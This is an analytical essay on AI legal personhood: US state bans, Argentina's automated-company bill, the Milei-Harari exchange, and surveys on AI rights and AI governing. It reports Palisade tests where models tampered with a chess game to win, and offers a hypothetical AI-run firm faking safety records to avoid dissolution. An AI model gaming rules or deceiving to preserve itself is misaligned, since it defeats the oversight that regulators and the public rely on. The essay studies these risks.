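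Speeches and bills are good evidence of what legislators fear and intend, but much weaker evidence of what the laws do, because courts weren't treating AI systems as persons before the laws passed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, brought the legal challenge to Utah's law that Rost mentions. The group argues that the law breaches the separation of powers, and the case is still pending. Even a ruling in its favor might not affect AI.

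The Oklahoma vote also carried little political risk, because opposing rights for software annoys almost nobody. A law requiring human managers, by contrast, could cost local businesses money and would attract lobbyists. The 94 to 2 vote shows that AI personhood is unpopular with politicians, but not that they would stop companies from handing decisions to AI.

### Whether the laws close the question too early

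Rost's main objection is that these laws have no expiry date, don't require legislators to revisit the question, and don't distinguish today's AI systems from later ones. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. He argues that a legislature that has declared AI non-conscious has no means of noticing if it is wrong.

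Rost also fears that officials who regard AI consciousness as legally settled would neglect it. He compares this to what happened after 1996, when Congress stopped the US Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to promote gun control. Congress didn't ban research on gun violence, but by his figures funding for it fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is rather loose, as he partly admits, because the AI bills don't touch research funding. Most research on AI consciousness also doesn't depend on money from the legislatures of Idaho or Ohio.

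As a modest remedy, he suggests that Oklahoma could limit its law to ten years, after which legislators would have to renew it. Alternatively, a scientific body such as the US National Academies could trigger a review by reporting that the evidence had changed. Britain set up a standing committee to advise on animal sentience as research progresses.

Supporters of a ban can reply to Rost that no ordinary law is permanent. A legislature that banned AI personhood in 2026 can repeal the ban by a simple majority in 2036, whether or not the ban has an expiry date. Until then, companies and courts know what the rule is. A ban also prevents a judge from granting personhood in a single unusual case before anyone has worked out who would pay for harm the AI causes. Supporters could add that a fixed expiry date would give AI companies an occasion to lobby for personhood, perhaps to escape liability.

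This is a good reason to deny AI personhood for now, but not to declare that AI can't be conscious. Whether a company should pay for the harm its software does doesn't depend on whether the software feels anything. Ohio could delete every reference to consciousness from HB 469 and keep all its rules on liability and management. Deleting those references would also prevent the bill from contradicting any law against cruelty to AI systems that legislators might later see a need for.

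Repeal is also harder in practice than in theory, because someone has to put time and political capital into it. An AI system that turned out to suffer would have no vote, and its owner might profit from the existing law. A required review every ten years would at least force someone to raise the subject. It would take little effort and leave the protection against blame-shifting in place meanwhile.

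### Argentina's bill

Argentina's current companies law dates from 1972. El Cronista explains that it has no provision for a company without persons, who may be humans or legal persons represented by humans. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 law. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented the bill in the Senate.

MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14 of the bill, which would create the "automated company", a company of any type that carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm that its software causes. The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), but it doesn't count companies that only use blockchain to keep records as DAOs.

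Reports differ on whether the original bill required a human in charge. Corporate lawyers told CNA in July that an automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the same bill as allowing boards of AI agents instead of humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

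Article 14 doesn't settle whether a company needs a human director. It removes the need for people in a company's "ordinary operation", but a director isn't usually an employee, so a company without staff could still need a human on its board. The disagreement probably comes from a separate provision that lets companies use AI for administrative decisions. That provision could mean that AI is a tool for human directors or that it can replace them. The first reading allows level 2, where a human reviews what AI decides, and the second would allow a company with no human reviewer.

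Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the rules would require a DAO to have a human representative for any act that needs a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it was formed. That liability would give the promoter a strong reason to check the software at the start, but perhaps less reason to watch it five years later.

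### Milei's case for non-human companies

Milei presented the plan to foreign investors in a Financial Times article. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported the article on 4 June, but RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026) dates it to 3 June. The difference may only reflect what time the Financial Times put it online.

He argued that AI would free people from the limits of the human brain, as the Industrial Revolution had freed them from the limits of human muscle. He concluded that Argentina should let AI develop without "premature and poorly understood regulation", and should recognise "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots and give them limited liability. He compared this to the founding of the Dutch East India Company and wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam had been for sailing ships.

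Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* quotes him as calling limited liability "a precondition for their existence". He was presumably talking about investors, since AI agents already run without it. Few people would invest in an agent's company if its judgments in unpredictable situations could cost them everything they own. This is probably true, but limited liability also means that somebody else would bear the losses when the agent's judgment was bad.

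A spokesperson for the president told CNA in July that no company or investment commitment was connected to the bill. One lawyer in Buenos Aires province, however, had received more than a dozen enquiries about it from entrepreneurs. Yonathan Arbel, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, thought Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage", but advised it to give AI agents a digital identity that people could check.

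### Harari's answer

Harari answered in the same newspaper on 8 June. At the World Economic Forum in January, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he had predicted that some countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons while others resisted, and that this would cause international tension. He had not expected a government to propose something similar within months.

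In an article translated in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari concedes to Milei that limited liability was one of history's great inventions and that AI-run companies could create a lot of wealth. But he objects that legal personhood would give AI access to the whole economic and political system. A company without humans could buy land, hire workers, sue people and give money to political campaigns.

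He expects such companies to be very good at finding gaps in the law. His evidence is a set of tests by Palisade Research in which AI models that were losing at chess to a much stronger program tampered with the game to win. He compares a country's laws to the game. The tests show that some models will change the rules when they can't win by following them, but not how often a model would do so in business, where the people it dealt with could notice and object.

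Harari's strongest argument concerns punishment. A human chief executive wants the company to succeed, but she also has a life outside work and doesn't want to spend 20 years in prison. An AI chief executive would have only the company. If bankruptcy meant the end of its existence, it might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, and no legal penalty would be worse.

Harari also used Milei's historical example to argue against him. The people who suffered from the Dutch company's legal privileges lived in Jayakarta, now Jakarta, which the company burned and rebuilt as its headquarters. He warned that Buenos Aires might resemble Jayakarta more than Amsterdam, with companies that no human runs governing its residents.

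### Milei's reply

Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* summarises a long reply that Milei published later in June. He wrote that giving AI agents legal personhood "does not mean launching the Judgment Day of Terminator". He was surprised by Harari's concern because Harari's book *Sapiens* praises limited liability.

Milei answered that nobody can imprison an ordinary company either, but courts can fine it, take its assets or dissolve it. He argued that the same penalties should deter an AI agent if it values its survival or its resources. He added that people already exploit loopholes, and no one abolishes corporations for that reason.

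Both men assume that the AI wants to survive, but they draw opposite conclusions. An example with invented figures shows how each could be right. Suppose an AI runs a shipping company whose only goal is to stay in business. In a good year, the company has a 95% chance of surviving if it is honest. Faking its safety records would raise that to 99% if it weren't caught, but there is a 20% chance that a court would find out and dissolve it. Its overall chance would be 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, so it stays honest. In a bad year, its chance of surviving honestly is only 10%. If faking the records raises that to 60%, with the same risk of being caught, its overall chance is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, so it cheats.

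Dissolution therefore deters a healthy company well, but not one that is already failing. The owners and managers of failing firms have always been tempted to gamble, but human managers can still go to prison after the firm is gone. A law on AI-run companies could partly address this problem by requiring them to hold a minimum amount of capital and transferring control to a human administrator as soon as they fell below it.

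Milei also claimed that AI might be more cautious than people, because it could calculate the consequences of its actions precisely. He cited *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov's collection of stories about robots that must follow rules against harming humans. But calculating precisely doesn't make anyone cautious. The shipping company cheats in the bad year because it has calculated the consequences. The researchers in Buenos Aires also warn that nobody can guarantee that current AI systems will follow given rules in every situation. *I, Robot* is also a poor example for Milei's argument, because in its last story, "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines secretly rule the world.

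His best argument was that AI-run organisations will appear whether or not the law recognises them. If they register as companies, officials can monitor them, fine them and seize their assets. This would work for businesses that want a bank account and a good reputation, but less well for those that prefer to hide. The president's spokesperson told CNA that DAOs wanting complete anonymity could keep operating outside the new rules if they gave up the legal benefits.

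Milei and Harari both wrote as if the bill would make AI agents legal persons, but only the company would be one. Harari's objection still largely holds, because the software could use the company's rights.

### The government's retreat in August

The Senate's committee on general legislation first discussed the bill on 23 June and returned to it in August. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, told the senators that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from all responsibility (La Nación's *Senado* reports the hearing). The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit defended the bill, saying it would make companies easier to monitor and trace.

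On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them, so that responsibility would not "come to nothing" after a disaster. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) presents this as a reversal and reports that the original bill had no such requirement. The announcement suggests that even the government's allies found the bill's safeguards missing or too weak, though it doesn't prove that the researchers in Buenos Aires had read the bill correctly.

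Bullrich left it unclear whether a human must be responsible. She spoke of "physical" people who would be responsible, but also of a management body with at least one legal person qualified to control automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If the final text allows a company in that role, one automated company might be responsible for a second, much as two American LLCs might own each other. The bill already lets a single-owner company hold shares in other single-owner companies, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Requiring a named human with the power to stop the software would remove the ambiguity.

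Parts of the bill unrelated to AI have also drawn opposition. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that officials from La Pampa and La Rioja told the committee the bill would take powers over company registration away from the provinces. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how senators feel about AI-run companies, since some may want them and still vote against the bill to protect a provincial registry.

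The bill had not become law by late November 2026. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) doesn't list it among the measures from a long Senate session that month, which dealt with primary elections, gambling and school bullying. If the Senate passes the bill, it will also need the Chamber of Deputies' approval. The deputies already have a separate bill on automated companies before them, with "human responsibility" in its title.

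## What the public and lawyers say in surveys

Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 to ban AI personhood, but in one survey about a third of US adults thought at least some AI systems should count as persons if they could feel pleasure and pain. Support for putting AI in government varies more between surveys, partly because pollsters have asked about giving it very different amounts of power.

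### Rights for an AI that can feel

Martínez and Winter surveyed 1,061 US adults for *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked about nine groups, including AI that can feel pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". Respondents said whether each group includes at least some "persons", insofar as the law should protect persons' rights, interests or well-being. They also said whether each group should have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each claim for six of the groups.

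| Group | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 91% | 91% |
| Unions | 75% | 82% |
| The environment | 54% | 61% |
| Corporations | 54% | 67% |
| Non-human animals | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 33% | 35% |

Sentient AI came last of the nine groups on both questions. Nearly one in ten respondents did not agree that at least some humans in their own country are persons, so confusion or careless clicking probably affects all of these figures a little. The public sees the environment and AI quite differently, although laws such as Utah's ban personhood for AI, land and plants in a single list.

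On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents said on average that sentient AI should have legal protection of 50, roughly twice what they thought it had, and that corporations should have 48. But far fewer of them would let a sentient AI sue than would let a corporation do so. Many people apparently think the law can protect a being's welfare without giving it legal powers, as it does with animals.

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, found a similar gap in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021. In the 2023 results, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI deserves respectful treatment, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. Treating an AI with respect takes little effort, whereas a legal right could oblige somebody to keep a machine running or pay it damages.

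Most Americans support a ban on developing such an AI. Support rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. People can support a ban and still want such an AI to be treated well if it is built, just as someone can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still be kind to the ones that exist.

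These answers don't show how people feel about rights for current systems, because only 17% of the nationally representative sample in the 2024 survey believed that sentient AI or robots already existed, while 45% said they didn't and 38% weren't sure. A respondent who would let a suffering machine sue might not give the same right to Luna, the agent that runs a San Francisco gift shop.

Martínez and Winter's sample is another reason for caution, because they recruited it through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to a more representative sample of 1,099 Americans, and the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, so the true level of support for AI personhood in 2021 may have been above a third. But they were also more liberal, and liberals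 in Martínez and Winter's survey were more willing to accept AI personhood, which may have raised the measured support. Demographic differences explained little of the gap between Pauketat and colleagues' two samples.

Opinions may also be easy to change. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers showed people examples of non-human legal persons, such as corporations and, in some countries, nature. Of those who had opposed personhood for AI, 16.6% changed their minds. If the same share of those who didn't endorse it in Martínez and Winter's survey had switched, support would have risen from 33% to about 44%. The change might not last, though, and people might switch back if an opponent showed them examples of companies that used a separate legal person to avoid paying their debts.

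Martínez and Winter did not ask whether an AI system should be able to own property or vote, although those rights matter more to whether AI could gain control than protection from cruelty does. Fewer respondents would probably support letting AI systems vote than letting them sue, because each AI vote would dilute their own. Support for property rights is harder to guess, because people might accept an AI system owning a small fund for paying damages but not blocks of flats.

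### Law professors

Martínez and Tobia surveyed more than 600 American law professors for *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* (2023), and 512 of them took part in the section on legal theory. The personhood question was almost the same as the one for the public, but it referred to "artificially intelligent beings" and did not mention sentience. The researchers divided the professors into three groups by how they had recruited them, and more than two-thirds of each group rejected personhood for such beings. Martínez and Winter report that just over 6% of the professors accepted it.

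Martínez and Winter think lawyers and laypeople probably understand the word "person" differently, because respondents to the two surveys also gave very different answers about other groups. That may explain much of the gap between 6% and 33%, but it probably also mattered that the question for law professors didn't mention sentience. Over 30% of the professors accepted personhood for some non-human animals, which can feel pain.

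More than half of the professors in each group rejected the idea that corporations include any "persons", which is odd because American law treats a corporation as a legal person and law professors know this. They presumably took the question to be about whom the law should protect for their own sake. Their rejection of AI persons is thus only weak evidence against more practical proposals, such as letting an AI system sign contracts so that victims have a fund to claim against.

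Martínez and Winter cite a separate survey of 500 law professors from around the English-speaking world. Just over a third of the professors saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing to sue, almost the same as the 35% of the public who thought it should have standing. Martínez and Winter take the match as a sign that the public's intuitions fit the law well. It could easily be a coincidence, because the professors were assessing existing law while the public was saying what the law should be.

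### AI in place of politicians

The best-known poll on AI in government appears in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). In January 2021 the Spanish university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. It asked how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, though only 16% strongly. In China 75% of respondents were in favour, and in the United States 40% were.

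The university's press release was headlined *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The question didn't mention robots, and a respondent could support the proposal while wanting humans to keep most of the seats. The proposal also combined giving seats to AI with reducing the number of human MPs, which is popular even without AI. Italians, 59% of whom backed the proposal, had voted in a referendum four months earlier to cut their parliament by more than a third.

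The most serious flaw is that respondents were told the algorithm would maximise their interests. People worried about AI control disagree about whether software would really do so. Given that assurance, it is perhaps surprising that 49% were still against.

Support also varied widely between European countries, from 31% in the United Kingdom to 66% in Spain. The European average matches a simple average of the nine countries, which gives Estonia as much weight as Germany. Each country had about 250 respondents on average, so chance alone could make a national figure wrong by six points either way. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most of those over 55 did not.

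Two years earlier, only one in four Europeans had said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019)). Support may have grown, but the later question also proposed a smaller role for AI. An algorithm with some of the seats can be in the minority, as SKAI is on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, while one that makes the important decisions has effective control.

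People were more cautious when the decision was about themselves. In the 2021 survey, about 30% of Europeans would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, 33% on a work visa and 25% on a mortgage. They gave these answers after being told that AI is often more accurate than humans. The 51% may therefore reflect dislike of politicians more than trust in software. When IE University asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans put ending corruption first, and Albania's prime minister also cited ending corruption when he introduced Diella.

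A more recent American poll was about giving AI far more power. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40 in autumn 2025. According to the wording published by Rasmussen Reports (2025), respondents were first told that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians. They were then asked whether, if AI kept improving, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. Of those surveyed, 41% supported this, 49% opposed it, and 10% weren't sure.

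The pollster's headline was *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). The headline was accurate, but more young voters opposed the idea than supported it, even after being reminded how unpopular politicians are. Still, 41% is a lot for a proposal that would leave an elected Congress with little to do. Some respondents may have been expressing annoyance, since their answers had no consequences and nobody expects the proposal to become law.

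| Poll | Who answered | What AI would do | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Europeans | Make important decisions about running the country | 25% |
| IE University, 2021 | Europeans | Take some seats in parliament | 51% |
| IE University, 2021 | Europeans | Decide the respondent's welfare payments | 30% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Likely US voters under 40 | Control most public policy decisions | 41% |

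None of these questions specified whether a human could overrule the AI, so the answers are hard to place on the control scale. Someone who accepts an AI that drafts welfare decisions for an official to check (level 2) might reject one whose decisions are final. The questions also didn't cover an AI minister or an AI manager that can dismiss staff. A better poll would randomly assign people to one of three descriptions of the same ministry, in which an AI system only gives advice, makes decisions subject to review, or makes decisions that nobody can overrule. Any difference in support would then be due to the amount of control.

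### Fear of losing control

Public opinion looks very different when pollsters ask directly about human control. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). If the same share of voters under 40 agree, at least a fifth of them must both want AI under human control and be willing to let it make most policy decisions, since 80% and 41% add up to 121%. They may think an AI government is under human control as long as voters can remove it.

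Fewer people fear an AI takeover than want AI to be controlled. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters, taken from 28 February to 2 March 2026, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Each figure has a margin of error of three points, so the difference could be chance. Republicans were more worried than voters overall, at 58%. But in the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. People may answer "too fast" because they worry about jobs or the environment, so that answer isn't a good measure of fear of AI control.

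It is also unclear what people imagine when a pollster mentions AI taking control. One respondent to the October poll, a truck driver from Minnesota, expected self-driving trucks to take his job and also brought up *The Terminator*. Automated trucking companies and killer robots are very different routes to AI control, but people who fear either one would give the same answer to a question about "control".

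Many Americans distrust the companies behind AI as well. YouGov interviewed 2,064 US adults in May 2026 for CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI because the companies wanted to gain more power and replace human workers. This is closer to the fear that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else than to the fear that AI itself will take control. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately.

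Surveys of experts don't separate the routes any better. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. A specific cause can't be more likely than all causes combined, so the wording evidently influenced experts too. Neither version distinguished an armed takeover from a gradual one through companies and ministries, and no large expert survey seems to have asked for a separate estimate of a gradual takeover.

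### How much opinion could change

Surveys can show what people would tolerate. If 70% of Europeans want a human to decide their welfare payments, a government that openly let software make the final decision would be taking a political risk, and strikers who opposed it could expect some sympathy. A quieter change might meet less resistance. In 2021 only 27% of Americans preferred AI to a human for a mortgage decision, but by late 2024 most loans through Upstart were arranged without involving anyone at the company. Most of those were personal loans rather than mortgages, but the borrowers presumably cared more about the interest rate than about who had approved the loan.

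Polls are poor evidence of whether AI will gain control, because the eight in ten Americans who want human control might not notice losing it if the same officials kept signing the decisions. Polls also can't settle whether an AI system deserves rights, because whether it can suffer doesn't depend on how many people think it can.

Public opinion matters more directly to Salib and Goldstein's safety argument for AI rights, which depends on AI systems trusting humans to respect those rights. A system that read these surveys would learn that fewer than half of Americans think an AI should be able to sue, even if it is sentient. It could reasonably expect a later legislature to take away its rights.
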